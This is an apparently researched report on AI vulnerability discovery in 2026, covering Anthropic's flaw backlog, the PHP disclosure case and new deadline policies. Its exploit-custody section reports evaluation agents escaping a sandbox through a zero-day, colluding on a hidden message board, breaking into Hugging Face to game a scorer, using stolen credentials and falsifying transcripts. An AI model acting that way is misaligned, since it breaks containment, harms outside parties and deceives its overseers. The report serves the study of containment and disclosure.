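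The backlog is growing. Between the two dates, the number of candidates rose by about 15,000 and the number of reports by about 3,500, or roughly four new candidates for every new report. In June, Garrity estimated that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear. At the average pace since May, about 21 reports a day, reporting the candidates left in November would take more than four years, although many will turn out to be duplicates or too minor to report. Based on RAND's data, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is 1.4 per cent. If 30,000 of the candidates are real, others would find about 420 of them every three months, and possibly many more now that people also search with AI models.

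Outsiders have had trouble reconciling the published numbers. In September, Garrity found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in the ledger, which also listed 245 withdrawn findings. Some of the missing patches may belong to flaws whose disclosure window was still open. Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Coordinated disclosure requires finders to withhold details until a flaw is patched, which leaves Anthropic as the main source of evidence for its own success.

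### The curl maintainers' review

The true-positive rate reflects the judgement of firms that Anthropic engaged. Maintainers, who know their own software better, sometimes disagree. The most detailed public example comes from curl, a data-transfer program and library that runs on billions of devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the case in his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026).

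Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never received it. Someone else with access ran the search for him, and he received the results on 6 May. The model had examined about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low-severity. Three were false positives that described limitations already explained in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The model also described about twenty other bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, almost all of them real.

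By the maintainers' standard, one of the five findings was valid. An outside firm that counted any real bug might have accepted two. Five findings are too few to refute a rate based on thousands, and curl is unusual because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in it over eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledges that those tools had easier bugs to find. He still concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it was much better than the earlier tools at analysing code. His judgement covers finding flaws in one project, not the exploit development that Anthropic gave as a main reason for restricting the model. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to him publicly.

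Stenberg does not doubt that AI tools in general find real flaws, but the number of good reports has become a burden. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day from all sources, twice the rate of 2025. Most were detailed and well argued, so the team had to take each one seriously. Halfway through a release cycle it had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on reports, and he worried about his colleagues' health and his own. Each valid report needs a patch and an advisory, so better filtering by the finder would not solve the problem. He asked the companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers.

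### The dispute over confidentiality

Anthropic's original agreements with its partners included confidentiality terms that kept findings inside the programme. Anthropic told Reuters that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) and that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). They wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Anthropic disputes only the form of the agreement and accepts that the contracts contained these protections.

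Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US representative, objected that the terms put everyone outside the programme at risk. His letter to Anthropic's chief executive appears in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that use similar software. He accepted that partners should vet the recipients, and he urged OpenAI to allow the same sharing in its restricted programme.

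On 18 May Anthropic announced that partners could, at their own discretion, share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure norms. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter. The timing makes that doubtful, because Computing and Quartz both reported that he sent the letter on the day of the announcement, while Babu reported that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. He may have raised the matter privately earlier, and other critics were making the same argument.

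The old terms probably did little harm when a partner found a flaw in its own product, because the partner could fix it and release an update, and secrecy before a patch is normal practice. The terms mattered more when the flaw was in software that many organizations use. The new list includes open-source maintainers, which suggests that some partners had been unsure whether they could report a flaw even to the people responsible for fixing it. The change also helped organizations that would never get the model. Quartz reported that findings were reaching community and regional banks through larger banks in the programme.

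The new terms permit sharing but don't require it, so a partner can still keep a finding to itself. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* noted that critics' main complaint remained, because a few dozen organizations would still see the findings first. Wider sharing also carries risks. Each additional recipient of an unpatched flaw could leak it, and a US agency that learns of the flaw from a partner may have to put it through the VEP.

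## Keeping working exploits secure, 2026

By November 2026 Anthropic was storing details of thousands of unpatched flaws and had working exploits for some of them. An evaluator in that position has to decide where to run its tests, who may read the results, how to store an exploit, what to send the software's maker and when to delete the rest. OpenAI has published much more about isolating its tests than about storing what they produce, largely because its isolation failed in July 2026.

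A model with internet access can use an exploit, or copy it elsewhere, before anyone reads the transcript. Carlini and colleagues kept Mythos Preview offline, but other tests that year were less secure. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) lists three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude entered real companies' systems during cyber evaluations. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 19 unauthorised online actions in ten test runs. Meta said one of its models hacked an outside system because an independent testing company set up the test wrongly (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

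### The Hugging Face incident

The test that failed at OpenAI should have left nothing dangerous behind, because it used ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of old, known flaws. OpenAI was running it on several models it had made less likely to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI (2026) reported that the test machines had no direct internet access but could install software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. The agents, copies of a model that were each supposed to work alone, found a zero-day in Artifactory and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly through zero-days in its systems, to look for a way to pass the test.

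OpenAI let researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety group, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Evaluators might so lower the risk by removing them or letting agents give up.

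Custody rules are usually written for cases where a person decides where an exploit goes. In this case, the system under test found the flaws, passed the attacks to other copies of itself and used them on outsiders before OpenAI's staff knew what it had. Encrypted storage would not have prevented this. Using old targets didn't prevent it either, because the agents got out through a zero-day in the equipment that ran the test.

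OpenAI missed several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Artifactory broke down on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. The security team later rebuilt it, which wiped an earlier message board before the people leading the response realised what it was. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

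OpenAI had told JFrog about one Artifactory flaw by 8 July. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came only on 19 July. Its staff connected the two events the next day, and on 21 July, after notifying Hugging Face, the company made its role public. It also told JFrog about the zero-day that had let the agents escape and others it found during its review. Fortune (2026) reported that JFrog confirmed it had fixed the escape flaw.

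The agents had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other online services, and a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of those services, and it briefed its Safety and Security Committee. Disclosure policies barely cover such warnings, because they focus on notifying the maker of the flawed software. Once someone has used an exploit, the victims also need to be warned, without waiting 90 days.

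### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI kept the internal research model that had led the attack, but deactivated it, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Work resumed case by case under stricter controls, and all cyber-related work had to meet the strictest level.

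OpenAI's August technical report describes the new design. High-risk tests are not allowed any route to the internet, either directly or through another service. They run in virtual machines behind two independent network barriers, so that one failure should not let a model out. OpenAI also began to isolate, restrict or replace the services that models could still reach, because Artifactory had been the way out in July.

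These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced offline environments for training and testing. Models now browse stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

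OpenAI tested the new barriers by giving its strongest models the source code and asking them to break out. According to 程, the models escaped from the virtual machines and found ways to get limited internet access through nearly every service that had to stay connected, such as logging and authentication. OpenAI conceded that complete physical isolation is not yet feasible because it needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments. An outside evaluator has a similar problem if the model it tests runs on the developer's servers.

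OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, combines these controls. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company monitors everything its most capable research models do. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Models must pass a safety review before employees use them and another before release. Employees can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident publicly, and the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

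OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene, and that also halts it if the system itself fails. Under the rules announced in August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. About an hour could therefore pass before anyone stopped a run, but an exploit can leak in seconds. The automatic pause matters more for keeping exploits secure because it doesn't depend on a person to act.

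Telling a model to stay within the test may also be an easier precaution. OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its customer products, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Evaluators turn off safeguards to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous, but this instruction might not hide much of the model's skill at writing exploits. Evaluators could check by running the same tasks with and without it.

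### Storing what a test produces

After a test, its results are safest with as few people as possible. OpenAI had the METR and Redwood researchers read about 1,300 transcripts at its offices, over six days in total, and kept the right to remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for a secure on-site environment for outside assessors. Anthropic shares its findings more widely because six security firms have to reproduce them. It would be prudent to give each firm only the findings it is checking and to withdraw access when it finishes.

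An evaluator should also encrypt exploits and log every time someone opens, copies or runs one. OpenAI has documented both measures for related material. It encrypted the research model after the July incident and is expanding the security logs of its research systems. For exploit files, both measures remain a recommendation. The logs also need to be kept where the model can't access them. Agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so a transcript can't be the only evidence of what an exploit did.

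Storing the report and the exploit separately limits what a single theft can reveal. Anthropic's ledger already lists each proof of concept only by its hash. But separation gives less protection than it used to. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built a Linux exploit from a public flaw's catalogue number and the code of its fix, in under a day and for less than $2,000. A thief with a similar model and a detailed report might not need the exploit file. Until a patch is out, the report therefore needs almost as much protection as the exploit.

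A software maker can usually start work on a flaw with an explanation, the affected versions and an input that triggers it. Mozilla's engineers rarely need more. A maker may need the full exploit if it doubts the flaw's severity, or if its fix may have blocked only one route to the flaw. When an exploit chain involves several makers, each could receive the link that affects its own software and a short statement of what the other links achieved. Google's Project Zero already tends to report one link at a time. Sending a maker more than it needs across a border may also require an export licence.

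### Keeping or deleting an exploit

A stored exploit is useful for checking the maker's fix and comparing one model with the next, and it can also settle doubts about a model's abilities. Other experts may want to run it before they believe a developer's claim, especially if the claim affects whether the developer releases the model.

However, stored exploits can be stolen, and even the NSA failed to prevent that. Cheaper exploit development strengthens the case for deletion. If a model can rebuild an attack from the report for $2,000, the evaluator loses little by deleting the file. The case is weaker for a chain that took many expensive attempts, and a rebuilt exploit isn't proof of what an earlier model achieved.

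The materials lose their value at different times, so they shouldn't all have the same deletion date. The table gives a suggested schedule.

| Material | Reason to keep it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Report and crashing input | The maker needs them to write and check a fix | Deletion matters little once the details are public and users have updated |
| Working exploit | It tests whether the fix stops the attack | When the maker has confirmed the fix |
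| Full exploit chain | It is evidence of the model's highest ability | After an outside expert has seen it work, and no later than the last of its links is fixed |
| Transcript | Investigators can see how the model behaved | After an agreed audit period; remove the exploit code sooner |
| Saved virtual machine | Others can repeat the test exactly | When the repeat tests end |

An evaluator that deletes the main file may leave other copies in backups, saved virtual machines and messages between staff. If staff encrypt every copy with a key they use for nothing else, they can make all the copies unreadable, including those in old backups, by destroying the key. This doesn't work for code that a model wrote into an unencrypted transcript, so someone also has to search for fragments of the exploit.

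Outside firms, software makers and the company that hosts the model may also hold copies. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention (the host does not keep customers' data). An outside evaluator could ask for the same terms. However, a developer that kept no transcripts could not have investigated an incident like the one in July, so keeping them for a short time under tight control may be better than not keeping them at all.

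A trained model can also retain what it learned from a test. OpenAI found that its research model had increasingly probed the systems around it during training and was rewarded when this worked. In one training task, an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface to copy the answer. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have contributed to the behaviour in July. This is evidence that a model can learn a general habit of attacking its surroundings, but it doesn't show that a model can recite a particular exploit. Evaluators should still keep transcripts that contain live exploits out of training data, because nobody can reliably delete one lesson from a finished model.

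### Proving possession with a hash

An evaluator that wants credit for a finding may feel pressure to publish it too early. A hash commitment, the method behind Anthropic's ledger, allows it to wait. In the fullest version, the evaluator takes its report m, chooses a long random value r, and publishes

c = H(m, r)

where H is a hash function. After the fix, it reveals m and r for anyone to check. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find another report and random value that give the same c.

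The random value r prevents an attacker from guessing the report from its hash. Suppose a report states only which of a program's 10 million lines contains an error and which of 20 common types the error is. Without r, an ordinary computer could hash all 200 million possible reports within minutes and find the one that matches. If r is 256 bits long, the attacker would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ random values for each possible report, which is infeasible.

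In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues published such hashes for several findings, including browser exploit chains, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in encryption libraries. They describe each one as the hash of a document. A long exploit file is hard to guess even without an added random value, but a short report is not. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of Anthropic reporting the flaw to the affected party, so a finding that waits in the backlog can stay secret for much longer.

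Anthropic's ledger had grown to 7,349 commitments by 2 November. Before the maker knows about a flaw, the entry shows only the hash and a date. After the report, it also shows the severity ratings. Anthropic takes the date from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash, so an outsider can rely only on the day when someone else saved a copy of the page. Withdrawn entries stay visible; otherwise, a company could commit to thousands of guesses and later show only the correct ones.

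Before a document is released, its hash proves nothing about its contents. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their files "could be empty". After release, the hash proves only that the document existed by a certain date. Someone still has to run the exploit on the old version of the software to learn whether it works. The hash also can't show whether a model or a person wrote the exploit, whether others already had it, or whether the company kept it safe.

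A list of successes also doesn't show how often the model was wrong. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) made this objection in April, when Anthropic had not said how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms. It added that researchers had found similar models reporting plausible flaws in code that was already fixed. Anthropic later reported a true-positive rate, but outsiders can't use the hashes to check it.

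Commitments also conflict with deletion, because the evaluator must keep the exact document and the random value until the reveal. The evaluator can avoid this conflict by committing to a report that contains only the exploit's hash. It can then delete the exploit and still reveal the report, though nobody will be able to test the exploit afterward. If the claim is important, an independent expert could watch the exploit run on the evaluator's premises and sign a statement before the exploit is deleted.

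### Pooled stores of unpatched flaws

Government programmes could collect even more unpatched flaws than Anthropic has by combining several companies' findings. When the US government announced Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, in July 2026, the Washington research institute FDD warned that the pooled data would be a "high-value cyber target". FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026) recommended strict access controls, continuous monitoring and a "zero-trust" design from the start. A zero-trust system checks every request, even one from inside its own network.

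If all stores are equally secure, pooling exploits in one store makes a theft less likely but larger. Suppose each store has a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, independently of the others. If one store holds everything, there is a 2 per cent chance of losing it all. If ten stores hold a tenth each, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, but losing everything is almost impossible. The average share lost each year is 2 per cent either way. Pooling is therefore safer only if the central store is better guarded than the separate ones, or if it gets flaws fixed sooner.

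A clearinghouse would usually add another copy, because the finder, the outside firm that checked the flaw and the software's maker all keep theirs. If each of the four holders has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given flaw within a year, the chance that it leaks rises to nearly 8 per cent. A clearinghouse may also bring together the parts of an exploit chain. If one company has found a way into a browser, another an escape from its sandbox and a third a kernel flaw, none of them can build the whole attack from its own files, but someone who stole the clearinghouse's files might.

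FDD's recommendations cover how to guard the data, but how much is collected matters just as much. To prevent duplicate searches and decide which flaws are urgent, a clearinghouse mostly needs to know the product, the affected component, the severity and the status of the fix. It could leave the exploits with the finders and request one only when a defender needs it. A thief who stole the remaining list would still learn where to look, and that knowledge is more useful now that a model can do much of the searching.

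## Shorter disclosure deadlines, October and November 2026

An unpatched flaw gets harder to keep secret as more people learn of it. In October 2026, AI companies, security firms and volunteers tried to keep two flaws in PHP secret until a fix was ready, but news of them leaked just before the work was finished. PHP is an open-source programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Within a month, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced that they would give software makers less time to fix flaws before disclosure. Neither mentioned PHP, but the case is a useful check on their reasoning.

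### The PHP flaws

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif was auditing PHP's source code with funding from Patch the Planet, a programme OpenAI launched in June to help open-source projects find and fix flaws. Weeks later, Google's security team Wiz independently found both flaws using the same OpenAI model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif said it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Attackers with similar expertise could therefore have found the flaws too.

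In one flaw, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could cause PHP to leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted memory, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Under the right conditions, either flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The risk was highest for sites that ran PHP inside the Apache web server, where a request could trigger the flaw before the site's own code ran.

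PHP's maintainers led the fix, which took about two months. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the foundation blamed a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus for delaying work on one flaw by months. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI staff, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others helped the maintainers and prepared protections in advance.

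On 20 October, the PHP team announced that it would release the fixes at 14:00 UTC the next day. According to Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026), the team did not describe the flaws or name the affected versions, and it reserved the right to release earlier if details leaked or attacks began. The flaws' catalogue numbers did leak, and the team brought the release forward, but accounts differ on how far. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) gives the time as 13:40 UTC, 20 minutes early, while PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) describes the release as a day early. Both would be right if the team had privately planned a 22 October release before it issued the notice.

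A catalogue number reveals little about a flaw, but attackers now need less information to exploit one. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits, so keeping a flaw confidential until release protects open-source projects less than it used to.

Many operators took their sites offline before the patch came out, as CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, and Britain's NCSC had advised. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) says the outages were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked those sites. Once the patch was out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get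 the update and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches and about three days before the public notice. The attempt might have come from a leak, an attacker who had found a flaw independently, or someone in the coalition testing defences. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies also saw attempts before the patches came out, and that proofs of concept were circulating by then. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), found no reports of mass exploitation.

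The first fix was also incomplete. Two days after the release, someone published a related flaw in how PHP tracks uploads. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) still described that flaw as unpatched on the morning of 19 November. The PHP team released seven critical fixes later that day, including one for a hole that the October patches had left open (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

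In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) calls the process a model of cooperation that broke down at the moment of disclosure. The case also supports both sides of the argument about deadlines. A second team found the flaws within weeks, and someone tried to exploit them before the patch, so the maintainers had good reason to hurry. But Calif found the flaw in August, and the fix came 51 to 81 days later, depending on the exact date of the find. If Calif had reported the flaw at once under a 30-day deadline, it would have published the details in September, before a patch was available.

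### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI used the PHP response as the basis for a general procedure for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its impact, and build and test a fix. They also have advanced AI models attack the fix, to find ways around it and similar flaws nearby.
2. Selected organizations get an early warning. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older version, a hosting company might test a workaround, and a security company might write filters that block malicious requests.
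3. The group brings in governments. For PHP, it contacted two White House bodies, the Super Intelligence Force and the Office of the National Cyber Director, as well as CISA and foreign partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install the patch.

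OpenAI would choose the early recipients by how many other people they protect, how long they need to prepare, and whether they can keep a secret. Maintainers have the final say. Each recipient gets only what its work requires, which may be a working proof of concept or a list of warning signs to look for in network logs. The group reconsiders its timetable if attackers use the flaw, details leak, a public code change reveals the flaw, or a stalled repair increases the danger to users.

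Early warnings help only if they stay secret, and the plan adds recipients at three stages before the release. If 50 organizations each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and has asked maintainers and operators how to balance the need to warn widely against this risk.

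It has also asked them how long disclosure periods should be, so the plan does not yet set a number of days. Another question is whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to patch machines they own or manage but can no longer log in to. Someone would then have to keep the exploit as a repair tool after the maker had released a fix.

### Project Zero's policy of 13 November

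Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy with a simpler rule that it calls "Full X". The team publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

The policy has few exceptions. If attackers are already using a flaw, the team publishes after seven days. It may publish at once if someone else has made the details public, and will publish early if the maker asks. It can also delay publication to prevent harm to users on a very large scale. Project Zero says it has granted such exceptions five times in 12 years. One exception can presumably cover several reports, since the team had counted ten extended cases by July 2025.

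Makers lose the 14-day grace period and the separate 30 days that users had to install a patch. Makers that release a fix quickly will still get more time before the details are published. Under 90+30, the details of a bug fixed on day 20 were published on day 50, but now they stay private until day 90. If a maker takes 85 days to release a fix, users have five days to install it before the details are published, down from 30.

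The team also wanted a rule that a computer can apply. Silvanovich writes that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old policy, staff had to negotiate with vendors over whether a bug counted as fixed and whether the grace period applied, and this was becoming unmanageable. The team will still track fixes, but a fix no longer affects the publication date.

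### Anthropic's policy of 16 November

For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the severity is critical or high, and after 45 days otherwise. The earlier limit was 90 days regardless of severity. If work on a fix is progressing as the deadline approaches, the maker can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are using the flaw, the limit is seven days, which can be extended by another seven.

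If a maker does not reply within 15 days, down from 30, Anthropic will take the flaw to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC. Anthropic still publishes the flaw when the disclosure deadline expires. After a patch comes out, it will generally wait 30 days, down from 45, before giving full technical details, so users have time to update. It may shorten this wait if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install.

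The new policy keeps the old promise to publish at the deadline or when a patch is released, whichever comes first, so a limited notice would still have to come before the full details. Anthropic does not specify how much it will reveal at the deadline if a flaw has no patch. This matters to users because a notice that names the faulty component may be enough for an attacker with an AI model to exploit the flaw.

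| | Project Zero | Anthropic, reports from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity; 45 for the rest |
| Maker patches early | Same publication date | Full details about 30 days after the patch |
| Maker needs longer | No extension, apart from rare exceptions | 14 days on request, if it is making progress |
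| Attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| Maker does not reply | Same publication date | Outside coordinator after 15 days |

The new deadlines may not cover many of Anthropic's reports, because they exclude flaws that no person has reviewed. This exclusion includes flaws from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic gave no other deadline for unreviewed flaws. By November, outside firms had not checked most of the reports Anthropic had sent. In 2027, reports that neither outside firms nor Anthropic's own staff have reviewed will have no stated deadline.

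Anthropic has also struggled to enforce the 90-day limit. In November it still had not published some serious flaws that were past it. It gave the maintainers another 30 days before it would publish them.

### Rediscovery in 2026

Both organizations justify the change mainly by rediscovery. Anthropic writes that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Silvanovich makes the same argument and adds that the second finder may be an attacker. Neither gives a rediscovery rate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws, but faster discovery does not show how often two people find the same flaw.

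Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 studies with data from 2026. In Kim and colleagues' Windows test, different models found some of the same flaws, and maintainers had patched some flaws before Anthropic reported them. Both are signs of rediscovery, but neither gives a reliable general rate. The PHP flaws had two known finders, though PHP attracts far more attention than most software. Large software makers could measure the rate by counting how many reports duplicate an earlier one before the fix is released.

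Without a measured rate, the formula from the earlier studies can at least show how much a deadline might matter. If, hypothetically, other people found half of all reported flaws within a year, the formula's rate λ would be about 0.693 per year.

| Days since the report | At RAND's 5.7% a year | At a hypothetical 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 45 | 0.7% | 8.2% |
| 60 | 1.0% | 10.8% |
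| 90 | 1.4% | 15.7% |

At the hypothetical rate, about one flaw in six would have a second finder within 90 days, and one in eighteen within 30 days. If most rediscoveries happen in the first few weeks, as they did in the Chrome records, a 30-day deadline would prevent fewer of them than the table suggests.

A shorter deadline lowers this risk only if the maker fixes the flaw sooner. For example, the deadline might drop from 90 days to 30 for a group of makers that would each have used all 90. If a maker speeds up and patches on day 30, the chance that someone else learns of the flaw before the fix falls by about 10 points, from about 16 to 5.5 per cent. If a maker still needs 90 days, the finder publishes on day 30, and the chance rises by 84 points, to 100 per cent. The shorter deadline therefore lowers the overall risk only if at least about 89 per cent of the makers speed up, or about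 99 per cent at RAND's rate.

This calculation understates the case for short deadlines by ignoring the protection users get from a published warning. However, it also understates the loss from publication, because it treats a flaw that one person has found in secret as being as dangerous as one that everyone can read about. Many second finders would also report the flaw to the maker. The calculation shows that the rate matters so much because the higher it is, the less secrecy there is to lose.

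Open-source maintainers are probably far below 89 per cent, judging by how few of Anthropic's spring reports had a known patch by November. A maintainer who agrees a manageable pace with Anthropic should do better. Project Zero mostly deals with larger companies, and it is giving even them until 2028 to reach 30 days.

### Severity and the patch gap

Project Zero sets one deadline for all flaws because severity affects the damage to users but not the chance that attackers will find the flaw. A finder has to consider the damage too, but a severe flaw does more harm both if an attacker finds it in secret while the finder waits and if the finder publishes it before a patch exists. Severity therefore gives no clear reason to choose an earlier date.

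Severity is a better reason to fix one flaw before another, and Anthropic's two deadlines encourage makers with limited staff to fix severe flaws first. But it is hard to decide which flaws are severe. Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating, and maintainers rate its findings lower than Claude does, so many flaws that start with 30 days will probably end up with 45. A maker that wants more time also has a reason to choose the lower rating.

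The two organizations disagree more sharply about when to publish details after a patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the details creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic still thinks waiting 30 days helps users.

Recent attacks support Project Zero's view. On 17 July 2026, WordPress, which many websites run on, released fixes for two flaws that together let an attacker take over a site without logging in. The security company Tenable found that exploits were public within hours and attacks began within days. Searchlight Cyber, which found the flaws, put the time from patch to attack at under two days. WordPress had turned on forced automatic updates, which probably protected more people than secrecy could have.

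Secrecy may last longer for commercial software, whose patches don't come with readable source code. A full explanation also helps attackers who lack a capable model or the skill to use one. Anthropic's 30-day period could still reduce the number of attackers, but users who count on a month to update are taking a serious risk.

### One exploit chain, three makers

Suppose an evaluator's model chains together three serious flaws, each in a different company's product. An attacker could use the first to get from a web page into the browser, the second to escape the sandbox through a graphics driver, and the third to take over the operating system's kernel. The evaluator reports all three flaws on 12 January 2027.

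Under Anthropic's policy, an outside coordinator will contact any maker that has not replied by 27 January. The disclosure deadline is 11 February, or 25 February with an extension. Under Project Zero's policy, the 90 days end on 12 April, assuming that the report date determines which deadline applies. A flaw reported on 2 February would get only 60 days and become public on 3 April, before the flaws reported three weeks earlier.

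The browser's maker releases a patch on 22 January. The driver's maker asks for an extension and finishes on 23 February. The operating system's maker never replies but releases its patch on 20 March.

| Flaw | Patch | Publication under Anthropic's policy | Publication under Project Zero's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 22 January | Notice on 22 January; full details on 21 February | 12 April, 80 days after the patch |
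| Graphics driver | 23 February | Notice on 23 February; full details on 25 March | 12 April, 48 days after the patch |
| Operating system | 20 March | 11 February, 37 days before the patch | 12 April, 23 days after the patch |

Project Zero's longer deadline works well here because every maker finishes before it. The drawback is that the kernel flaw stays secret and unpatched for 67 days. At the hypothetical rate of 50 per cent a year, the chance that someone else finds it in that time is about 12 per cent. Anthropic's deadline gives the maker a stronger reason to hurry, but if the maker doesn't, attackers get 37 days with a public flaw and no patch. If the maker had replied and been given an extension, attackers would still have had 23 days.

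The early browser patch breaks the chain for everyone who installs it, but not everyone will, and attackers can study the patch to help them find the flaw. Under Anthropic's policy, by 23 February attackers could learn about the kernel flaw from its publication, the browser flaw from the full details, and the driver flaw from the new patch. Until 20 March, they could rebuild the chain from public information and use it on anyone who had missed the browser and driver updates. People who had installed both would still have an unpatched kernel flaw, which an attacker could combine with another way into the machine.

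Neither policy has a rule for chains, so each flaw follows its own timetable. The evaluator could reduce the danger by not revealing that the three flaws work together until the last maker has fixed its flaw. Anthropic could also delay publishing the kernel details under its clause for fixes of "exceptional remediation complexity", but a maker that doesn't answer its email would have a weak claim to the extra time.

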